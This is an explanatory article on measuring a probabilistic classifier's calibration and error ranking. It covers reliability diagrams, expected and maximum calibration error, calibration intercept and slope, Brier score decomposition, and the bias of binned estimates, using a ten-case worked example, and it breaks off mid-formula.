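# Calibration and retention curves: testing a classifier's probabilities and its uncertainty

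## What do accuracy, calibration and error ranking each tell you?

A probabilistic classifier sorts inputs into classes and gives each class a probability. For a photograph of a mole, it might give 0.8 to "benign" and 0.2 to "malignant". Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Calibration is how well its probabilities match what happens. Of the cases to which it gives 80%, about 80% should turn out as predicted. Error ranking is how well a measure of uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones, so that a person who checks the most uncertain answers finds the mistakes. A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on another, and much confusion in the field comes from treating one as evidence of another.

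### From raw scores to a decision

A neural network classifier first computes one raw number per class, the logit, which may be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a yes-or-no question, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns a single logit z into the probability of "yes". Both formulas give numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the classes, but those numbers need not match how often each class actually occurs. Doubling the three logits raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, for the same input and the same predicted class.

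The classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Usually that is the class with the highest probability, which for a yes-or-no question means a decision threshold of 0.5. The threshold can change when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative. If a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. This threshold gives the lowest expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, someone has to find a good threshold by trial and error, and do so again whenever the costs change.

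An uncertainty score is any number used to rank predictions from most to least certain. The simplest choice is one minus the confidence. Disagreement among several separately trained networks can also serve as a score. The score need not be a probability, since only the order matters.

### Ten predictions

The arithmetic throughout uses an invented example of ten predictions from a classifier, listed from most to least confident. Three of them are wrong.

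| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Prediction | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

The classifier gets 7 of 10 cases right, an accuracy of 0.70. Its mean confidence is 8.1/10 = 0.81, so if it were calibrated, we would expect about eight right answers. It therefore looks overconfident, but ten cases are far too few to establish that.

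Error ranking compares each wrong prediction with each right one, which gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Case 10 has a higher uncertainty score than all seven right predictions, case 7 has a higher score than five of them, and case 3 has a higher score than two. The score puts 14 of the 21 pairs (0.67) in the correct order. This fraction is the failure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score unrelated to error would get about 0.5.

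If the three mistakes had fallen on cases 8, 9 and 10, accuracy would still be 0.70 and mean confidence still 0.81, but all 21 pairs would be in order. If they had fallen on cases 1, 2 and 3, no pair would be in order. Accuracy and the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be the same either way.

### What "calibrated" means

Take a single event, such as rain tomorrow. Write X for the input, Y for the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it does not) and f(X) for the probability that the classifier gives to rain. The classifier is calibrated if

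P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every value p that it gives out. In words: gather all the inputs that received the probability p, and the event happens in a share p of them. This is a property of groups, so one dry day after a forecast of 80% proves nothing. As Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, stresses, someone who holds calibrated predictions can work out how many of the events will occur, but not which.

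With three or more classes the definition splits. The weakest of the common versions, confidence calibration, concerns the predicted class only. Writing Ŷ for that class and c for its confidence, it requires

P(Y = Ŷ | confidence = c) = c

Class-wise calibration applies the yes-or-no definition to every class k in turn, so that P(Y = k | f_k(X) = p) = p, where f_k(X) is the probability given to class k. Full calibration looks at the whole vector of probabilities at once. Among all inputs that received the vector q = (q₁, …, q_K), class k must occur with frequency q_k, for every k:

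P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = q_k

Full calibration implies both weaker versions, confidence calibration and class-wise calibration, but neither of these implies the other. Silva Filho and colleagues built a set of 40 cases to show this in one direction.

| Predicted probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Cases | How many were class 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 10 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10 | 3, 4, 3 |
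| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 10 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 10 | 2, 7, 1 |

Class-wise calibration holds because, for every class, the predicted probabilities match how often the class occurs. For example, class 1 received a probability of 0.4 in twenty cases, and eight of those were class 1. Confidence calibration fails, however, because the confidence in the first two rows is 0.4, but the predicted class was correct in only 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 cases, or 0.35.

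A forecaster can pass a calibration test while naming the wrong class as the most likely. In a small example from *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026), a forecaster always gives three classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the classes occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The forecaster names class 1 and is right 40% of the time, so it passes the test of confidence calibration exactly, even though class 2 is more likely and class 3 is a third as likely as forecast.

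Confidence calibration can hide errors even with two classes, though Silva Filho and colleagues describe the versions of calibration as equivalent in that case. Suppose a classifier gives rain a probability of 0.8 on 100 days, of which 90 are wet, and 0.2 on another 100, of which 30 are wet. Both probabilities are too low. Yet the predicted class is right on 90 + 70 = 160 of the 200 days, or 80%, which matches the classifier's confidence of 0.8 in each prediction. Its confidence is too low on the first 100 days and too high on the second, and the two errors cancel.

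Most papers still measure this weak version. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 metrics and calls confidence calibration the most common form. Its popularity in work on neural networks goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017). Papers use it for practical reasons. Some classifiers report only the top class's probability. One reliability diagram, a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, is enough to check confidence calibration, whereas class-wise calibration needs a diagram for each class. Full calibration is even harder to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to test for it grows exponentially with the number of classes.

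Confidence calibration, the weak version, doesn't constrain how probability is divided among the classes other than the predicted one. That division can matter a great deal. Lane's example is a safety-critical system in which the right action depends on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. A doctor who reads "80% benign" may care most about how the other 20% is divided between a harmless cyst and a cancer.

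The names for these versions of calibration are inconsistent across papers. Guo and colleagues called their version "perfect calibration", and many later authors call it "top-label calibration". In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), however, Gupta and Ramdas use "top-label" for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each predicted class. "Canonical", "strong", "joint" and "multiclass" calibration all mean the full version.

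### Calibrated and useless, accurate and overconfident

A forecaster who always states an event's base rate, meaning its overall frequency, is calibrated without knowing anything about the individual case. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best to give rain a probability of 0.3 each time. This is calibrated because all ten occasions received 0.3 and it rained on 0.3 of them. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* extends the point to any number of classes. A predictor that ignores its input and gives the overall class frequencies satisfies even full calibration, as does one that knows the true probabilities for every input.

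With a threshold of 0.5, Brier's unskilled forecaster predicts "dry" ten times with confidence 0.7 and is right seven times. This forecaster is as accurate as the classifier in the ten-case example and better calibrated. But the confidence is the same every time, so it can't help anyone find the three mistakes. Brier's own score, the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome (0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible), does distinguish skilled from unskilled forecasts. The constant forecast scores 0.42, while the forecasts actually made on those ten occasions scored 0.19.

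The constant forecast lacks sharpness, or resolution, which is how far the observed frequencies for different forecasts spread out from the base rate. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian football league matches with the bookmakers' final odds. It finds the two level on calibration error, so a person could take the model's probabilities at face value, but the odds forecast results better because they are sharper.

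The opposite failure is an accurate classifier with inflated confidence. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time but gives every answer about 99.9% confidence. Over a thousand predictions, that confidence implies about one mistake, but the classifier makes fifty. Its error ranking could still be good or bad. If the wrong answers all have a confidence of 0.998 and the right ones 0.9991, a reviewer who checks the fifty least confident answers catches every mistake, even though the probabilities are poorly calibrated. If right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, the reviewer catches mistakes only by chance.

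Error ranking also differs from what medical statisticians call discrimination, or how well a model ranks people who have a condition above people who do not. Patients with predicted risks of 0.05 and 0.95 are far apart in a ranking by risk but tied in a ranking by uncertainty, because the classifier is equally confident in both predictions. Good discrimination doesn't show that a model is calibrated either, since a model can rank patients correctly while overstating everyone's risk. Authors often don't check calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of discrimination and 36% with a measure of calibration.

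### Weather forecasts and rejected characters

Calibration comes from meteorology. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table that grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and gave the share of each group that was followed by rain. Rain followed eight of the fifteen forecasts between 40 and 49%. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state probabilities they didn't believe. He also warned that agreement between forecast and observed frequencies isn't enough to show how useful forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often they are near 0 or 1. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, which gave researchers a large record of human forecasts to check. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*,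 concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities. Dawid treated calibration formally in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) and noted that someone who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain would also be calibrated.

Interest in error ranking began separately, with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) designed a recognition system with a channel for each character and one more for rejection, and looked for the design with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. In 1970 he assigned penalties to errors and rejections. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the system should keep a prediction only when its chance of being wrong is below one fifth. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from this work, in which rejected cases are usually deferred to a person, who decides them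 instead.

Chow's rule keeps the five of the ten cases with confidence above 0.8 and defers the rest. The confidences of the five kept cases imply 0.25 expected errors, but there is one, so the loss is higher than the rule's user would have planned for. A clinic that instead has staff to check exactly half of its cases would defer the same five under any score that ranks them last, whether or not that score is a calibrated probability. A retention curve shows how much error remains as the share of cases checked changes.

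## How is the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency measured?

Calibration is a property of groups, so every measure of it pools cases and compares their predicted probabilities with the outcomes. Some measures sort the cases into bins, and others fit a curve through them.

### Building a reliability diagram

The analyst first decides which probability to check. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, it is the predicted probability of the event. For confidence calibration, it is the classifier's confidence, and the event is that the predicted class is correct.

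The next step is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and sort the cases into them by predicted probability. Each bin gives one point on the diagram, with the mean predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency, the share of cases in which the event happened, on the vertical axis. Apart from chance variation, a calibrated classifier's points all lie on the diagonal.

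With bins of width 0.1, the ten cases fall into three bins and leave the others empty.

| Bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

All three points lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Points above it would mean that the classifier is right more often than its confidence implies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so authors often print a histogram of the probabilities beneath it. Some use bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal width, which avoids empty bins.

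### Expected and maximum calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For a yes-or-no event, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it as

ECE = E |P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X)|

This is the absolute gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, averaged over all inputs. In a finite sample nearly every case may have its own probability, so this quantity has to be estimated from bins. Write n_m for the number of cases in bin m, acc_m for the share that are right and conf_m for their mean confidence. With n cases and M bins, the usual estimate for confidence calibration is

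ECE = (n₁/n)·|acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n)·|acc_M − conf_M|

For the ten cases, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. Bins half as wide would give 0.25 for the same predictions, so an ECE means little unless the author also states the bins.

The ECE of 0.11 equals the difference between mean confidence (0.81) and accuracy (0.70) only because the classifier is overconfident in every bin. If it were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, those errors would cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE, which takes the absolute value of each gap before adding them up.

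However, errors can still cancel inside a bin. Suppose half the predictions in the top bin have a confidence of 0.91 and are always right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its gap is zero, although every confidence is off by 0.09.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

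MCE = max over m of |acc_m − conf_m|

The MCE is 0.15 for the ten cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recommends it for high-risk applications, where the worst error matters more than the average one. Since the MCE doesn't weight bins by the number of cases in them, a nearly empty bin can determine it. If case 10, which was misclassified with a confidence of 0.53, had a bin to itself, the MCE would be 0.53.

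### Calibration-in-the-large, slope and smoothed curves

Medical statisticians use different measures, mostly for models that predict a patient's risk of a yes-or-no outcome. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) arranges them in four increasingly strict levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration.

Mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. One measure is the ratio of observed to expected events. In the ten cases, seven answers are right and the confidences sum to 8.1, so the ratio is 0.86. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports this ratio for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, 1.23 times the number expected from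 the model's probabilities.

The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error on the logit scale. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the sigmoid function σ. The analyst fits one number, a, to the observed outcomes:

P(Y = 1) = σ(a + logit(p))

If the intercept a is 0, the predictions are right on average. A positive value means they are too low, and a negative value means they are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the logit of a 10% predicted risk gives a risk of about 20%.

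Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. To check this, the analyst fits a second number, the calibration slope b:

P(Y = 1) = σ(a₀ + b·logit(p))

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. With a slope of 0.5 and a₀ at zero, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to an actual risk of 81%, and a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of 19%, while a prediction of 50% is correct. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the middle. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) reports that POSSUM, a score that predicts death after surgery, had a slope of 0.86 across ten studies, against 1.03 for a later version that weights the same variables differently.

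In the 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, developed at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. The model overestimated average risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than among the patients used to develop the model (31%).

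A slope of 1 doesn't establish calibration on its own. A model that multiplies everyone's true odds by four has a slope of exactly 1, but it predicts a risk of 50% for patients whose true risk is 20%, and 80% for patients whose true risk is 50%. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, looked at 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Even an intercept of 0 together with a slope of 1 isn't enough, because two numbers can describe only a shift and a stretch. Predictions can be too high in one part of the range and too low in another, and still produce both values.

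Medical researchers draw a smoothed calibration curve to find errors of that kind. They regress the outcome on the predicted risk with a flexible method such as loess, which fits a separate small regression around each point, instead of sorting patients into bins. A curve close to the diagonal indicates moderate calibration, which is the same condition as the basic yes-or-no definition of calibration. The integrated calibration index is the average distance between each patient's predicted risk and the curve. It is a smoothed counterpart of the ECE, and it depends on the choice of smoother much as the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Smoothed curves also need a lot of data. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, and accepts the intercept and slope alone for smaller datasets.

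Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this a utopian goal. In the multiclass literature, "strong" calibration is a different concept that concerns the whole vector of probabilities.

Other terms also change meaning between fields. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) compute a text classifier's "calibration slope" by fitting a straight line to correctness against confidence, without logits. They read a slope below 1 as underconfidence, the opposite of the medical reading. A straight line flatter than the diagonal can lie above or below it, so the slope alone doesn't show whether a classifier is underconfident or overconfident. A positive calibration-in-the-large means overconfidence in their paper, whereas a positive calibration intercept in medicine means that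 the predicted risks are too low.

### Proper scores

The measures so far look only at calibration. The Brier score and log loss grade each probability against its outcome, so they also depend on how well the forecasts separate cases in which the event happens from cases in which it doesn't. For a yes-or-no event, with p_i the probability for case i and y_i the outcome (1 or 0), the common form of the Brier score is

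BS = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

This score runs from 0 to 1 and is half of Brier's original score, which adds the squared errors for both classes. The constant rain forecast that scored 0.42 on Brier's scale scores 0.21 on this one.

Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the class that occurred):

LL = −(1/n) Σ [y_i·ln(p_i) + (1 − y_i)·ln(1 − p_i)]

Both scores are proper: a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected score by stating it. They are in fact strictly proper, since any other statement gives a worse expected score. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Suppose rain has a true probability q and the forecaster states p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't, so its expected value is

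q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p = q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses this result to show that the penalty for small errors is mild, since a probability that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

The expected log loss is −q·ln(p) − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The curve bends upwards there, so the expected loss is at its minimum.

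Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper, including the average absolute error, |p − y|. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who states 0.7 expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A forecaster who states 1 expects an error of only 0.3, so this score rewards exaggeration. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe the share of wrong classifications as proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. A forecaster who states 0.51 therefore does as well as one who states the true 0.7.

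Two strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. In the ten-case example, with "the predicted class is right" as the event, the ten confidences have a slightly better Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.7 (0.207 versus 0.210) but a worse log loss (0.648 versus 0.611). The scores differ most on confident mistakes, because squared error can't exceed 1 and log loss has no upper limit. If the confidence on case 3, which was wrong, rose from 0.95 to 0.999, its squared error would go from 0.90 to 1.00 and its log loss from 3.0 to 6.9.

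*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) reports the same contrast among methods that condense a large collection of decision trees into a short list of rules, each with a probability attached. An older method, RuleCOSI+, gave more than 70% of its rules a probability of exactly 1, while the paper's replacement, also called RCProb, gave no rule that probability. For collections built by gradient boosting, the two methods had similar Brier scores when averaged over 23 datasets (0.223 for RuleCOSI+ and 0.210 for RCProb), but log loss fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

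### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy, who co-wrote the 1977 study of US rain forecasts, showed in 1973 how to divide the Brier score into parts. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits this as the first decomposition of a score. Suppose the forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities. Group k contains the n_k cases that received the probability x_k, and the event happened in a share ȳ_k of them. The overall event rate is ȳ.

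Within a group, write each error as two steps, from the forecast to the group's observed frequency and from there to the outcome:

x_k − y_i = (x_k − ȳ_k) + (ȳ_k − y_i)

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(x_k − ȳ_k)(ȳ_k − y_i). Summed over the group, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The sum of squared errors in the group is then

n_k(x_k − ȳ_k)² + n_k·ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k)

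where ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k) is the variance of outcomes that are all 0 or 1. The variance of the outcomes over the whole dataset, ȳ(1 − ȳ), divides in the same way into the average variance within groups and the spread between them:

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = (1/n) Σ n_k·ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k) + (1/n) Σ n_k(ȳ_k − ȳ)²

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) derives both steps from the one fact that the deviations within a group sum to zero. Putting the two together gives

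BS = (1/n) Σ n_k(x_k − ȳ_k)² − (1/n) Σ n_k(ȳ_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. It resembles the ECE but uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution measures the spread of the observed frequencies around the overall rate, so higher is better. Uncertainty here is the variance of the outcomes. It doesn't depend on the forecasts and is unrelated to a model's uncertainty score.

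The split is exact when all the cases in a group have the same probability. With many distinct probabilities, a common approach is to use the average prediction in each bin, as in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023). For the ten cases, with each confidence replaced by its bin's mean, the terms are:

- Reliability: 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.083² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0138
- Resolution: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0.667 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.0133
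- Uncertainty: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

The Brier score is then 0.0138 − 0.0133 + 0.21 = 0.2105. The original confidences score slightly better, at 0.2072, because averaging within bins discards a little information, since the right answer in the lowest bin has the higher confidence. The binned classifier does no better than a constant 0.7, which scores 0.21. Its partial separation of right answers from wrong ones lowers the score by 0.0133, but its overconfidence raises it by 0.0138.

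Similar splits exist for other proper scores. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) gives a version with two terms, calibration error and refinement. For the Brier score, refinement is uncertainty minus resolution.

### A better Brier score with worse calibration

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a Brier score above 0. For example, someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. Authors nonetheless often treat the score as a measure of calibration. Lane writes that lower scores mean a well-calibrated model, and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, though it adds that the score also reflects accuracy.

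Murphy's split shows where this reading fails. Suppose rain falls on 30 of 100 days. The first forecaster predicts a 0.3 chance of rain every day. The second predicts 0.8 on 50 days, 30 of which are wet, and 0.1 on the other 50, all of which are dry.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.145 | 0.15 |

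The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because both of the stated probabilities are too high, but has a much better Brier score, because the gain in resolution outweighs the loss in reliability. Combining models can have a similar effect. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that averaging, stacking and boosting can improve a proper score while creating or amplifying miscalibration.

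Real forecasts can improve through better calibration or better resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four kinds of rain forecast for Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in 2016. For each kind, they computed the Brier score of the original forecast, a recalibrated version, and a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of rain. Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score. Discrimination, which corresponds to resolution, is how much lower the recalibrated version scores than the constant forecast.

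| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-model ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The constant forecast had a Brier score of 0.244, better than the raw ensemble from a world-leading forecasting centre. The ensemble contained information about rain, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. Statistical correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by improving its calibration, although the ensemble lost some discrimination. The logistic model scored 0.026 better than the corrected ensemble, but nearly all of that gain came from discrimination rather than calibration.

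Comparing Brier scores between datasets is even less safe, because the uncertainty term changes. In simulations based on US health survey data, Hoessly compared a model that predicted everyone's true risk of being a smoker with one that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 0.1. The biased osteoporosis model had the better median Brier score, 0.064 compared with 0.168, because osteoporosis is rarer and so easier to predict with a small squared error.

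The Brier score can also be the same for different kinds of miscalibration. In another of Hoessly's simulations, with true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, one set of predictions was always 0.1 too high and another was randomly 0.1 too high or too low. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176. Calibration-in-the-large distinguishes them because only the first set was too high on average.

### Why ECE needs a proper score beside it

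ECE has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure resolution. A model that always predicts the overall class frequencies can have an ECE of zero, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, so a perfect ECE doesn't show that a forecast is informative. In the ten-case example, replacing every confidence with 0.7 lowers the ECE from 0.11 to 0 but makes the Brier score slightly worse, from 0.207 to 0.210.

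A method with a low ECE can still be a poor classifier. In Obregon's comparison for gradient boosting, DefragTrees had the lowest ECE (0.042, against 0.057 for RCProb) but the worst Brier score (0.362, against 0.210). Its macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that gives each class equal weight, was 0.54, against 0.83 for RCProb. Across both kinds of tree collection in the study, DefragTrees gave its predictions a mean probability of 0.72 and was right 72% of the time. Its probabilities were close to correct because they were low, in line with its poor accuracy. Obregon's statistical tests also didn't establish that the methods differed in ECE, which is another reason not to choose a method by ECE alone.

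Obregon concludes that authors should report calibration measures and proper scores together. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues put less weight on overall scores, because these mix discrimination and calibration. They consider a calibration plot and a separate measure of discrimination essential, and find proper scores most useful for choosing between models on the same data. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, reports ECE, MCE, the Brier score with its three parts, and the calibration intercept and slope. The researchers calculate calibration separately for each held-out set of images and average the results, because if they pooled sets with different cancer rates, overestimates in one set could offset underestimates in another.

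## How far can a measured calibration error be trusted?

Binning can distort a measured ECE in either direction. Wide bins hide errors, while bins with few cases show errors that aren't there.

### One set of predictions, several answers

For the ten cases, the ECE is 0.11 with three bins and 0.336 with one bin per case. When each bin holds one case, its accuracy is always 0 or 1. A correct answer with confidence 0.78 then counts as a gap of 0.22, although it isn't evidence of miscalibration.

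The last column of the table gives the average ECE of an imaginary classifier that has the same ten confidences but is perfectly calibrated, so an answer with confidence 0.78 has a 78% chance of being right.

| Bins | Measured ECE | Average ECE under perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for all ten cases | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Three bins of width 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Five bins of two cases | 0.18 | 0.18 |
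| Ten bins of one case | 0.34 | 0.26 |

With three bins, the perfectly calibrated classifier would on average have a higher ECE than the measured 0.11, so this result is no evidence of miscalibration.

### How bins hide errors and chance adds them

Suppose a model gives half of its cases a probability of 0.499 and the other half 0.501. The event never happens in the first half and always happens in the second. Every probability is off by 0.499, so the true ECE is 0.499. But if the analyst uses fifteen bins of equal width, a common choice, both values fall in the same bin. The mean probability and the observed frequency there are both 0.5, so the measured ECE is zero.

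Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that for any bins fixed in advance, some distribution of cases gives a measured error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. They also tested VGG16, an image classifier they had already recalibrated. On 25,000 held-out ImageNet photographs, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with fifteen bins (the root of the mean squared gap, not the mean absolute gap). Using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice as high.

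Chance works in the opposite direction. Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of 20 cases, all with confidence 0.9. On average 18 answers are right, but a given sample may well have 17 or 19, and the absolute value counts either result as a gap of 0.05. Averaged over all possible samples, the gap is about 0.05. For n cases with probability p, it is roughly

√(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

Reducing the gap tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many cases, so the bin would need 2,000 cases to bring the gap down to about 0.005. Adding more bins of 20 cases doesn't help, because the gaps are absolute values and can't cancel out.

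Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the combined effect in simulations whose confidences followed those of real image classifiers. The usual estimate could be too high or too low. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size and also depended on the true calibration curve, which an analyst doesn't know.

### Small test sets and comparisons between models

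An ECE above zero doesn't by itself show that a model is miscalibrated, and small test sets can reveal only large errors. In a simulation with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, Roelofs and colleagues tested for miscalibration, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, it reliably detected only errors above 10%.

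Comparing models by ECE is also risky, because the bias depends on their confidences. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated and each is tested with 20 cases per bin. The expected ECE is about 0.08 for a model whose confidence is always 0.7, but about 0.016 for one whose confidence is always 0.99. Chance variation alone therefore makes the less confident model look about five times worse calibrated.

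The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on ten image classifiers, using curves fitted to the data to estimate which method was best for each. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the same answer for only three classifiers, while choosing by their own less biased estimate of calibration error did so for seven.

### Repairs and their assumptions

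More data alone doesn't guarantee a good estimate. According to *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026), binned ECE converges to the true value if the bins become narrower while the number of cases in each grows, and if the true calibration curve has no jumps. Without some such assumption, no method works for every distribution. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows this for the squared calibration error, the average squared gap. If a model can give every probability in a range around 0.5, any estimator of this error will be off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution, no matter how many cases it uses.

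The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of cases. Modern classifiers often give most cases a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all cases in the top bin. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins for every binned estimator they tried. Their own estimator also chooses the number of bins, by adding bins as long as the observed frequency keeps rising with confidence. This assumes the true curve never falls, which is plausible for most trained classifiers but not certain.

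Debiased estimators subtract the part of the gap that chance is expected to produce. For a bin with n cases, a mean prediction of p and an observed frequency of ȳ, the corrected squared gap is

(p − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

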